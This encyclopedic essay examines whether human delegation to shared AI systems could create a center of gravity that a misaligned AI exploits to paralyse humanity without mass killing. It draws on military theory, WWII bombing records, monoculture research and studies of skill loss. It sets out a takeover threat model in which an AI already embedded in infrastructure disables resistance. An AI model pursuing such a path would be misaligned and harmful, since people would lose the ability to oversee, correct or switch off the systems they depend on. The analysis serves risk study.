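# Delegation to AI as a self-created center of gravity for humanity

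## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

In military theory, a center of gravity is whatever holds an opponent together, so that a blow to it can bring down the whole. Writers on AI risk ask whether an AI system with goals of its own could take power away from people. The argument that humanity is creating its own center of gravity applies the military concept to this question. It concerns what happens to people's ability to resist once the same AI systems, or very similar ones, run their communications, logistics, finance and defense.

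The argument starts with a problem facing any attacker who wants to disable humanity without killing it. An army has a headquarters to attack, but eight billion people under many governments have no single equivalent. If one country's telephone network goes down, its neighbors can still talk, trade and fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about extinction: people live far apart and in different circumstances, and some of them may adapt even after a severe disaster. The lack of a single target is one reason to doubt that a hostile AI could defeat humanity without mass killing.

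Someone who makes the center-of-gravity argument can accept all of this as a description of the present. They worry that people will gradually make it untrue through their own purchases, each of which is sensible by itself.

### Terms

A *center of gravity* is the focal point that holds an adversary together, so that a blow there unbalances the whole. In a carpool of five commuters, it may be the person who organizes the rides, even if someone else owns the best car. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz applied the phrase to war, and *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003), by the US Army officer and historian Antulio Echevarria, stresses that Clausewitz meant neither a strength nor a weakness. The concept also presupposed *connectedness* (*Zusammenhang*), the degree to which an adversary's parts depend on one another and act as one body. Five people who each drive themselves to work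 lack this connectedness, so they have no center of gravity, even if their mornings are similar.

*Strategic paralysis* makes an adversary unable to act by disabling what directs and connects it, without destroying its forces or people. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, a study of two American theorists of air power, defines it as a strategy meant to disable the enemy rather than destroy him. He adds that nonlethal intent does not always prevent deaths. That qualification matters when the target is a species. People will die in cities that go without food deliveries for long enough, so "without mass killing" can only describe the method, not the death toll.

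A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines alignment relative to a particular party and notes that a system faithful to its developer may leave its users with less control. A company that used an obedient AI against its customers would pose a different danger from the one discussed here, in which neither the developer nor the users want what the AI pursues.

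*Delegation* means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, with or without human review. A driver who follows a navigation app has delegated the route, and so has one who glances at the map but always accepts the app's choice. The *provider* is the company that develops a model and supplies access to it. A *fallback* is a way to keep a function going when the AI system that normally performs it is absent or distrusted. A paper map is a fallback for the navigation app if the driver can still read one.

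*Monoculture* is wide use of the same or similar models, so that many users make the same errors on the same inputs. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field that holds a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against drawing conclusions from that comparison alone.

In a *common-mode failure*, several systems meant to back each other up fail together from one cause. For example, if someone sets two alarm clocks but plugs both into the same socket, one power cut silences them both. *Correlated failure* is the wider term for failures that occur together more often than independent ones would, whatever the reason. In a *cascade*, one failure causes the next. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common causes from cascades in their discussion of infrastructure, and note that correlation alone does not show that a cascade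 occurred.

### The premises

With these terms the argument takes five lines.

1. An attacker can paralyse only a target whose parts are connected enough to fall together.
2. Humanity as a whole is not such a target today.
3. Delegation to the same or similar AI systems could make it one.
4. A misaligned AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would already sit at the connecting point, because people would have put it there.
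5. Such an AI could therefore disable human resistance without mass killing.

The test behind premise 1 comes from a later article by Echevarria (2012), *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*. He advises planners to look for a center of gravity only if a telling blow to one part of an adversary would have the same effect on the rest. He says the parts may be connected politically, ideologically, geographically or "electronically", and the electronic connection is the one that matters here.

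Premise 2 gets support from *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. The essay observes that political leaders in the English-speaking world, Europe, Russia and China would not all defer to any one set of experts. Its purpose, however, is to explain why people would fail to agree on shutting down a dangerous AI. The same disunity that denies an attacker a single target also makes a joint defense harder to organize.

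In the AI literature, the idea closest to premise 3 is a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thought, people can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without an abrupt takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, calls loss of control "passive" when it comes from over-reliance and "active" when AI systems themselves undermine oversight. The center-of-gravity argument needs both in sequence, because over-reliance creates the target that a misaligned system then exploits.

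The claim that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined is familiar from writing on AI takeover, such as Cold Takes' well-known *AI could defeat all of us combined*. Premise 4 adds that the AI is already inside when the conflict begins, with the access its work requires, as in a scenario that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketched in 2019. In its essay, MIRI supports this premise by arguing that the system that threatens humanity will almost by definition be the most powerful one around, and that people promptly connect such a system to anything that makes money or saves lives because it performs best on the widest range of tasks. MIRI concedes that the market could remain a patchwork with no single best model. Premise 4 would then be considerably weaker, because the dangerous system would hold some of the connecting points and its competitors would hold others.

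The step to line 5 is the loosest, because premise 1 states only a necessary condition for paralysis. Paralysis also requires that someone be able to disable the center of gravity and that people have no fallback once it is disabled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says an active loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opening. Premises 1 to 3 concern only the deployment environment, and premise 4 assumes that a powerful, misaligned AI is placed in it. None of the premises mentions fallbacks.

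### Three routes to a connected target

Premise 3 covers three different situations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The same model, from the same provider, may schedule freight, screen payments and handle a ministry's correspondence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this single-model systemic risk.

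Alternatively, many separate systems may respond alike. In this case, the five commuters drive separate cars and never speak to each other, but every car's navigation contains the same mistake, so all five arrive at the same closed bridge. Hacker and colleagues classify this as multi-model risk and attribute it to institutions using models with similar training data or architectures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

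Systems with no link between them can fail at the same moment if they have all had the same weakness since training and all meet the same trigger. Suppose ten ports each run their own scheduling model, and each model has a 1 percent chance of failing in some unusual situation that confronts all ten at once. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10^20. If all ten have the same blind spot, it is 1 in 100. The expected number of failed ports is 0.1 either way. Sienicki and Sienicki note that, in general, expected losses add up the same way whether or not failures depend on each other, but dependence can change the chance of severe losses everywhere at once. A port that checks only its own model's error rate therefore can't tell whether the failures are independent or shared.

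In the extreme case, institutions that all use one model make perfectly correlated errors, a result that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing in 2021. Errors will usually be less correlated across models from separate developers, but it is hard to tell how much less from how often the models agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree merely because some questions are easy and others hard. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If instead half the questions are so easy that neither model misses, and each model independently gets 60 percent of the hard half right, each is still right 80 percent of the time, but the agreement rises to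 76 percent. The second model is then a less reliable backup than the averages suggest, because both models are wrong on 8 percent of questions rather than 4. Since this overlap comes from the difficulty of the questions, buying a more different model might not help.

Strictly speaking, similar models do not give humanity a center of gravity. They fail Echevarria's test because damage to one port's model does nothing to the other nine. An attacker would have to present the same trigger to all ten, which takes more work, though the result may look the same from outside. Echevarria holds that the search for a center of gravity should not displace this kind of approach, in which many separate elements are struck simultaneously.

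Finally, many different systems may depend on the same data center, type of chip, dataset, or base model that several companies adapt. These systems can fail together even if they behave differently in every other respect, just as five commuters with different cars and different maps all stay home if the town's only filling station runs dry. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis" about shared models and data. It holds that when different users rely on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), or on models with the same training data, the same people are more likely to lose out everywhere.

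These situations overlap. Common training data is a shared part that makes models respond alike, and Hacker and colleagues count a base model used by hundreds of applications as a single-model risk. The distinction is useful for choosing remedies. A second provider helps if the first one's system fails, but it helps much less if both trained on the same data, and not at all if both rent space in the same data center and it has an outage.

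It also matters for premise 4, which fits some of the three situations better than others. An AI that runs everything is itself the connecting point. If models are merely similar, being one of them gives an AI no power over the others unless they all share the misalignment or find a way to coordinate. If the shared part is a power supply or a chip factory, the connecting point isn't an AI, and a misaligned system would still have to gain control of it.

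### Evidence from separate fields

The premises come from separate literatures. The first premise and most of the vocabulary come from military theory. Reliability engineering, the study of how and why equipment fails, supplies the analysis of common causes, and research on algorithmic monoculture supplies much of the evidence for premise 3. Premise 4 comes from AI takeover scenarios, which are mostly reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the whole, and doubts accumulate with each step. Someone who gives premise 3 an 80% chance, premise 4 an 80% chance if premise 3 holds, and the final step an 80% chance if both hold should put the conclusion at about even odds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

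Findings from one field can also have different implications in another. Hedden and Raghavan conclude, mainly from studying hiring, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. One of their reasons is that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. That reason doesn't apply to payment systems and power grids, which have no such quota and can all work or all fail on the same day. The critics' alarm about hiring doesn't apply to other fields automatically either. An applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same screening software has a real grievance, but that is not evidence about whether armies and central banks depend on one model.

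## When a society can be paralysed: the requirement of connectedness

Clausewitz took the idea of a center of gravity from physics. Echevarria traces it to lectures by Paul Erman, a physicist who taught at the Prussian war college, which Clausewitz ran from 1818 to 1830. Gravity pulls on every particle of an object, but a physicist can usually treat the whole pull as if it acted at a single point. If a push at that point upsets a chair's balance, the whole chair falls over. A heap of sand also has a center of gravity, but a blow there only scatters some of the sand, because the grains aren't attached to each other. Clausewitz saw the same limit in war, where the effect of a blow can spread only as far as the enemy's parts are connected.

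Echevarria also uses the physics to argue that a center of gravity is not a strength. A soldier's center of gravity, roughly behind the navel, moves when he puts on a rucksack, though he is no stronger than before. A boomerang's center of gravity lies in the air between its arms. Echevarria blames much of the confusion on the standard English translation of Clausewitz's *On War*, which has "sources" of enemy strength where the German has no such word.

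Clausewitz's own example comes from early 1814, when Napoleon faced two advancing armies, a Prussian one under Gebhard von Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Karl Philipp Schwarzenberg. Napoleon defeated Blücher, then turned on Schwarzenberg and drove him back. Neither victory was decisive, and the allies recovered and beat him a month later. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher until the Prussian army was finished. Blücher had fewer men, but he was the more enterprising commander and the others followed his lead, so Clausewitz reasoned that without him the Austrians would have withdrawn too. This reasoning holds only if the Austrians depended on Blücher. If Schwarzenberg had not cared what happened to him, destroying the Prussian army would have left Napoleon still facing the larger one.

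Different things hold different enemies together. For Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great it was their army. Clausewitz thought that in a country divided by factions it is mainly the capital, and in a small state with a powerful protector, the protector's army. An alliance is held together by its common interest, and a popular uprising by its leaders and public opinion. Some enemies have more than one center of gravity. In Echevarria's example, Germany faced an Anglo-French center in the west and a Russian one in the east during the First World War. Others may have no center that a single attack can reach. Echevarria warned in 2003 that defeating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan might not bring down its cells in Europe or Singapore.

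Clausewitz meant the concept of a center of gravity for wars that aim at the enemy's complete defeat. An AI trying to end human resistance permanently would be fighting that kind of war, so the concept fits this case better than it fits many of the wars to which armies have applied it.

### Warden's rings and Boyd's links

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose staff drew up an air plan for the 1991 war against Iraq, thought every organized enemy has centers of gravity. He pictured the enemy as five concentric rings, each with at least one center of gravity. Leadership is in the middle, followed by what he called organic essentials (such as electricity and fuel), infrastructure, population and, on the outside, the armed forces. As Fadok explains, a planner who can't find a ring's center of gravity divides the ring into five smaller rings, and divides those again if necessary. Dividing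 all five rings twice gives 125 smaller rings to search.

Warden applied the model to any organization that directs and sustains itself, including guerrilla groups. Richard Newton, a retired lieutenant colonel, defends this broad use in *Strategic Paralysis in Irregular Warfare*. He argues that leaders are always the center because they decide whether to keep fighting in every kind of war. An attacker who can't reach them directly can influence them through the outer rings, though this takes longer.

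Echevarria complains that Warden found so many centers of gravity "as to reduce the concept to absurdity". He cites the 1991 war, in which General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, identified three Iraqi centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and the country's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. His air commander, General Charles Horner, identified twelve, ranging from the national leadership to railroads, airfields and ports. The difference suggests that the two generals meant different things by the term.

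Warden defined a center of gravity as the point where the enemy is most vulnerable and an attack is most likely to be decisive, which is a reasonable guide for choosing targets. But this definition assumes that the enemy's parts are connected, which Clausewitz thought one had to establish. A planner who applies Warden's rings to France, Nigeria and Japan will find leaders and power stations in all three, but won't learn whether trouble in one affects the other two. Humanity as a whole doesn't even meet Warden's own condition, because it sustains itself but has about two hundred governments, each its own inner ring, and nobody directs the whole.

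John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a theorist after retiring, offers a version of paralysis that doesn't require the enemy to have a single central command. He described all fighting as a race through four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop"). The side that completes them faster and more accurately leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. In Fadok's comparison, Warden attacks the physical form of command, while Boyd attacks the process of deciding. Boyd also reversed Clausewitz's approach. He assumed that an enemy has many hubs that draw their strength from cooperating, and he advised cutting the connections between them. This leaves "noncooperative centers of gravity", which are intact but can't help each other. Fadok objects that speed only matters against an opponent who has to hurry. Mao Zedong, by contrast, planned to beat a stronger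 Japanese army by prolonging the war.

Boyd's picture fits humanity better than Warden's, since humanity is already a set of hubs. But cutting a connection disables only those who depend on it. Countries that can feed, police and defend themselves would carry on if they lost contact with each other. They would find it much harder to organize a common defense, which is a serious loss, but an attacker would still face many opponents.

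### The industrial web

The claim that modern economies are fragile because their parts depend on one another predates both men's work. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, developed it in the 1930s as the "industrial web" theory. They never set it out in one document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, pieces it together from lecture notes and course texts.

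In a 1939 lecture, Major Muir Fairchild taught that a modern economy depends on each of its elements continuing to work. Part of his evidence came from the United States, where the strain of mobilizing for the First World War had caused transport congestion, food and fuel shortages, and labor unrest without any enemy bombing. It seemed to follow that bombers could stop an entire economy by destroying a few well-chosen parts, and that civilians whose daily lives had fallen apart would then press their government to make peace.

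The theory predicts that damage will spread through the economy and that people will give up. The second prediction largely failed in Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which examined German factories and records as the war ended, found that bombing badly damaged morale. Germans lost faith in their leaders and wanted the war to end, but most kept going to work. They lived in a police state and had few ways to act on what they felt.

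The prediction about the economy did better, though not at first.

### Ball bearings and oil

Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because German war production could not do without them and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of them. On August 17, 1943, American bombers damaged those plants so badly that their September production was 35 percent of its earlier level. If plants elsewhere kept up their output, Germany still had about two-thirds of its usual supply (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.675).

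The attackers lost 36 of 200 bombers in the August raid and 62 of 228 in another on October 14, and then stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months. The Germans put one official in charge of the recovery, with priority for workers and materials, and spread production over more sites. Recovery was easier because the bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machines inside them. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and factories drew on the large stocks they already held. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its original level, despite further raids. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. The Survey's director for overall effects later called them "sadly useless" in an article carried by Outlook India.

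Other industries also had more slack than outsiders had guessed. In early 1944 the bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, but the German air force accepted more planes in March than it had in January. A member of the Survey's staff recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that British raids on Hamburg even eased a labor shortage, because the city's bank and restaurant workers became available to the shipyards.

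Oil was different. Germany got most of its fuel, and all of its aviation gasoline, from a small number of synthetic plants. These plants were making 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944, but only 17,000 in September. The Germans responded much as they had at Schweinfurt, with another official in charge and as many as 350,000 workers. But the plants were too large and complicated to break up and move, and this time the Allies kept bombing them.

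The largest plant, Leuna, shows how close the race between bombing and repair was. Bombers shut it down on May 12, and about ten days later several thousand workers had part of it running. After another raid on May 28, they restarted it in six days. They had reached 75 percent of capacity by early July, when a third raid stopped the plant for two days. The raids and repairs continued almost to the end of the war. Leuna averaged 9 percent of capacity over the period, and keeping it there took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50 percent more than the 12,000 tons dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry.

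The damage also spread, as Fairchild had said it would. The same plants supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, and the biggest synthetic rubber factory closed because its hydrogen came from Leuna. Fuel stocks were practically gone within six months. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians on the Vistula, but they could not move for lack of gasoline.

According to the Survey, the attack on railways and canals was the decisive blow. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in the week ending August 19, 1944, and 214,000 in the week ending March 3, 1945. Coal went by rail and nearly everything ran on coal, so even unbombed factories ran short of it.

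In August 1941, former instructors from the school had named power, transportation and oil as the main targets in Germany. Attacks on transportation and oil had the effects the theory predicted, and the Allies never made a serious attack on power. So Schweinfurt doesn't show that the industrial web was a fantasy. But success took a long, heavy campaign. The Allies dropped three times the tonnage in the second half of 1944 that they had dropped in all of 1943, after German fighter opposition had collapsed and while armies were closing in on the ground. A critic of Warden in War on the Rocks similarly argues that the search for a decisive blow has led the US Air Force to neglect the kind of long campaign that works.

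### Iraq in 1991

Warden had a good answer to the German record. Only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Germany fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, so planners could attack only a few things at a time, and the defenders had months to recover. Precision weapons would let planners hit everything important at once. Warden argued that a modern state has a small number of vital targets, which are expensive and hard to repair and have few backups. If most of them failed on the same day, nobody would have the means to organize repairs. The Survey limited its conclusion about attacking single industries to the weapons of 1943 and early 1944.

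The plan Warden's staff wrote for Iraq treated electricity, retail petroleum and weapons of mass destruction as the centers of gravity. Warden expected that destroying them would leave Iraq's leadership unable to resist American policy. The air war grew far beyond that plan. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, counted 41,309 strikes, including those on troops in the field. Most of Iraq lost electricity early in the war.

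The leadership still gave orders. Twelve days into the bombing, Iraqi troops crossed the Saudi border and took the town of Khafji. Iraq was still firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the last week of the war, and its army left Kuwait when Baghdad told it to. Olsen's *Strategic Air Power in Desert Storm*, a study of the attempt at strategic paralysis, acknowledges that the campaign succeeded militarily but did not change the regime.

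The political scientist Robert Pape made the best-known case against Warden in his book *Bombing to Win*. Pape asks how any bombing strategy is supposed to turn damage to a target into a political result. He answers that bombing works when it convinces an enemy that his army can't succeed. On this reading, the bombing of Iraq worked by damaging its forces in Kuwait, not by striking leaders and communications in Baghdad. Warden held that his theory had existed before the war and that "the facts validated the theory". He could point out that Iraq lost control of its skies and never regained it.

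Pape has the stronger argument here, because orders were still getting through after weeks of accurate bombing. But Iraq is a poor test of total collapse, because the coalition wanted only to get Iraq out of Kuwait and reduce its offensive power, and it did both. Echevarria thinks nobody should have been looking for a center of gravity in such a limited war.

Later wars came closer to a proper test of Warden's method. Fox and Kopsch argue in *Moving Beyond Mechanical Metaphors* that the campaigns in Afghanistan in 2001, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011 all became attempts to remove a regime's leadership. The regimes fell, but they say soldiers who had served one government became insurgents under many different leaders. The method had worked against the state, but people continued to resist without one.

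### Three questions

These campaigns suggest three things to ask about any supposed center of gravity.

1. Does a blow at one point carry to the others?
2. Are there substitutes for what the blow destroyed?
3. Is repair slower than the next blow?

To paralyse a society, an attacker needs a target that the rest of the society depends on, that has no substitutes, and that can be hit again before it recovers. At Schweinfurt, Germany had substitutes and the next attack came too late. The attacks on Germany's oil met all three conditions.

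How much a plant can produce under attack depends on the time between attacks as well as on how fragile the plant is. Suppose a plant needs 10 days to restart after each attack. If attacks come every 100 days, it works 90 percent of the time, and a 10-day stock is enough to keep its customers supplied during each stoppage. If the same plant is attacked every 12 days, it works 2 days in 12, or 17 percent of the time, and no stock of ordinary size will last.

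The answers are hard to know in advance. Allied planners left the German power system alone partly because they believed the grid could cover losses in one area with power from another. The Survey concluded that they were wrong. The system had so little spare capacity that German officials worried in secret meetings that the Allies would notice, and 45 power stations held almost 40 percent of its total capacity. The Survey's conclusion is still an estimate, because the Allies never carried out the attack.

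Connectedness alone doesn't make a society vulnerable to paralysis, because links can also carry help. A power line can spread a failure or bring in electricity from a neighbor. Germany's bombed towns could call in fire crews from the towns around them. Fox and Kopsch even treat interconnection as the main reason modern opponents are resilient. Whether links help or hurt depends on what travels along them, whether the neighbors are still functioning, and how the links are arranged. A network with a few very busy hubs can survive many random failures but still break up if someone removes the hubs.

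### Humanity without AI

The three questions can now go to humanity as it would be if no AI ran anything important.

The effects of most blows would not spread very far. Each government has its own chain of command. No power line joins the Americas to Europe or Asia, and even Japan runs its eastern and western grids at different frequencies, with limited capacity to pass electricity between them. The world has well over a hundred currencies. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no single command controls all of those weapons.

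There are links, though, and some are strong. Much of world trade is in dollars, most data between continents goes through undersea cables, and a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. In 2008 losses on American mortgages helped cause a recession around the world, and recent software outages have crossed borders within minutes. But the recession fell far short of paralysis. Governments kept meeting and organized rescues for their banks.

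Some places have more substitutes than others. Most food is eaten in the country where it is produced, and many farming families grow much of what they need. In a village, people who know each other can keep order for some time without hearing from the capital. A large city has fewer substitutes, and a city-state that imports nearly all its food has fewer still. Separation also limits how much places can help each other, since Brazil can't send spare electricity to Berlin.

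Because damaged sites can be repaired, an attacker has to keep hitting them. An enemy with command of the air needed 22 attacks to keep one German oil plant mostly idle for a year. Keeping every country paralysed at once would require repeated attacks on thousands of sites on every continent, while the countries that had escaped sent help to those that hadn't. Nobody has had the means to do this except through nuclear war, which would be mass killing on a vast scale.

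Premise 2 of the argument, that humanity today is not a target that can fall as a whole, therefore describes a world without AI well, though single countries can be much easier targets. The separation that protects humanity depends partly on who operates its infrastructure. If the same system made the decisions for two power grids with no wire between them, a failure in that system could still disable both.

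If governments recognized a common enemy and joined forces, humanity would become more of a single target, even though joining forces would be sensible. The governments would form an alliance, and Clausewitz lists common interest as the center of gravity of alliances. They might also come to rely on one leading power, as the allies of 1814 relied on Blücher.

Echevarria warns that an enemy who has lost a true center of gravity might still retaliate, "much like a spider whose legs continue to strike after it is dead". He takes the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who called this "insensate war". States have prepared for it. Every British prime minister, for example, writes sealed orders for the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines to open if the government at home is gone. An AI that silenced every capital in the same hour would still have to deal with crews like these,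 and with any soldiers or engineers able to reach the data centers it runs on. It could try to disable them one group at a time, but then it would no longer be winning with a single blow. If it left the nuclear forces alone and they fired, the result would be the mass killing that the argument assumes the AI would not need.

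## Why delegation grows and becomes hard to reverse

One AI could end up running several countries' power grids without anyone planning it. MIRI expects people to hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically", because each handover makes something cheaper, faster or more reliable.

The process begins when an AI does some task better or more cheaply than people do. Users who check its decisions fall behind users who don't. Organizations then let go of the staff, skills and older systems they used for the task, and build new work on top of the AI. By then, switching it off is harder than it would have been at the start.

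Delegation to AI looks harmless at first. In 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. MIRI observes that a gain like this soon becomes the baseline. Once a data center's budget is based on the lower figure, going back means using two-thirds more energy for cooling (1 / 0.6 = 1.67), and the manager who proposes it has to explain why.

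### Why users stop checking

MIRI asks readers to imagine two investment firms with equally powerful AIs that recommend trades. One firm employs a team to work out why the AI recommends each trade before anyone acts on it. The other firm follows the AI's advice without this review. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes much more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

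The example assumes that the AI is reliable, but the pressure to stop checking can exist even when it isn't. Suppose every unchecked trade makes $100, except for one in a million, which loses $200 million. The firm then loses an average of $100 per trade. But at 1,000 trades a day, the disaster will take about four years to happen, on average, and until then the firm will report profits of about $25 million a year. A competitor that checks its trades may have lost its investors by then. So a firm can lose out to competitors by checking even when the checking is well worth its cost, as long as the failures it would catch are rare.

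Even an early disaster may not reverse delegation. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, more than $440 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor took over the firm the following year. Other firms still did not go back to trading by hand.

Rules can remove the competitive pressure to delegate if they bind everyone. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but none of them can save money by flying a large passenger jet with one pilot, because regulators require two. Armies have no such regulator. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing advanced AI as a national security problem, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have to rely on automated defenses. They call this "erosion of control" and expect it to come through many small decisions that each save time or money.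 They also think dependence reinforces itself, because when AI-managed companies set the pace, their suppliers and competitors need AI to keep up.

Kulveit and colleagues add that pressure in one part of society spreads to others. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. Economic power also shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. A company that replaces its workers with AI no longer has to fear a strike, and it has more money for lobbying. If airlines saved enough by automating other work, they could spend some of the savings lobbying to repeal the two-pilot rule. Rules in one field may therefore not hold while everything around them changes. But Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strongly pressure spreads in these ways, and a rule with many voters behind it can last a long time.

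### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. It deals mainly with industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person's skills fade from lack of use, but taking over demands more skill than routine operation because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have. An organization could therefore seem safe for years after automating and get into trouble only when its older staff retire.

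Later measurements support parts of this. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. A few months later, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI, a drop of about a fifth. The study was not a randomized trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

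In an experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with math practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but scored 17 percent lower than the control group on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

How much skill people lose therefore depends on the skill and on how they use the AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes a much broader prediction, that people may lose critical thinking, decision-making and even the ability to care for each other. The colonoscopy evidence can't establish that. But Krook gives a good reason why people might stop deciding for themselves. If an AI acts in everyone's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, anyone who insists on making their own gets worse results, so practice becomes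 less and less worthwhile. This can happen without the AI being misaligned, and there may be no failure to warn anyone.

### A model in which dependence outlasts its cause

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put lost skill into a mathematical model of financial markets. The model contains many investment institutions, some of which trade on AI predictions and some on human judgment. These are its main variables:

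- φ is the share of institutions that use AI.
- ρ is the degree to which the AI systems share the same errors.
- β is the strength with which prices feed back into the real value of what people are trading.
- d is the weight a manager gives to the AI's output over their own judgment.
- σ² is the variance of the errors in human judgment.
- κ is the rate at which relying on AI makes human judgment worse.
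- c is the career cost to a manager of departing from what everyone else does and then doing worse.

Human judgment changes from one period to the next according to

σ²(t+1) = σ²(t) × (1 + κ × d(t)).

A manager who never relies on AI (d = 0) stays as good as before. If a manager relies on it completely (d = 1) and κ is 0.02, the value in Meng and Chen's simulations, the variance doubles in 35 periods. Reliance (d) rises whenever the AI looks more accurate than the manager, and it also drifts toward other managers' level of reliance. Relying on the AI makes the manager worse, so the AI looks better by comparison and the manager relies on it more.

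If the career cost c slowly rises, the mixed market stops being stable at a critical value, c*, and the share of institutions using AI jumps. If skills don't fade (κ = 0), lowering c below c* brings the mixed market back. If they do fade, c has to fall further, to a value that Meng and Chen call c**. For example, if c* is 10 and c** is 6, then at a career cost of 8 a market stays dependent if it has already taken up AI and stays mixed if it never did. The gap between c* and c** grows with κ and with the time the market has spent dependent.

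Meng and Chen also prove that a gap can appear in models of this type only if something builds up during the dependent period and makes the alternative worse. Lost skill could do this, but they note that reorganization or lost institutional knowledge could too. This is the most useful part of the paper for fields other than finance. A hospital that has closed its night laboratory, or a railway that has scrapped its manual signals, has also made its alternative worse.

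The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the benefit of using AI grows as more others use it. This is doubtful even in finance, because an investor who thinks differently can profit when the crowd is wrong. Career fears must also push managers strongly to do what others do. Relying on AI must always erode skill and never build it, but the hint-giving chatbot is a counterexample. A firm in the model also can't recover by hiring someone who never lost the skill.

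In Meng and Chen's simulations of 500 institutions, dependence on AI took about 8 years to develop and more than 15 to reverse after they removed the career pressure. The ratio between these times depends on κ, a parameter they took from general research on forgetting rather than from data on fund managers. In a run that began with 10 percent of institutions using AI, adoption levelled off at about 40 percent.

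Meng and Chen's market data don't directly test the persistence. American filings show large investors' portfolios becoming more alike, which could happen without anyone losing skill. Meng and Chen measure dependence by counting phrases about AI and about human judgment in investment advisers' disclosures. Firms that had used AI for longer used relatively more of the AI phrases, but the count only shows how firms describe themselves, and their staff may still be able to value a company without AI.

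### The cost of switching off

When Thomas Edison died in October 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes in his memory. MIRI tells the story to show how hard it is to turn off something that everyone uses, and says critics objected to the lost productivity and the risk to lives. In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, President Hoover (1931) rejected the idea because stopping fire protection, water supply, sanitation, elevators and hospitals "even for an instant" would kill someone somewhere in the country. Edison had opened his first commercial power station in Manhattan only 49 years earlier.

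Hoover asked people to turn off their lights for one minute instead. Households across the country did so on the evening of October 21, according to American Heritage's *The Greatest Inventor Dies*. They could manage without light for a minute, and the pumps and hospitals kept their power. A country that depends on AI might similarly be able to stop the uses it can spare, such as writing advertisements, long after it has lost the ability to stop the rest.

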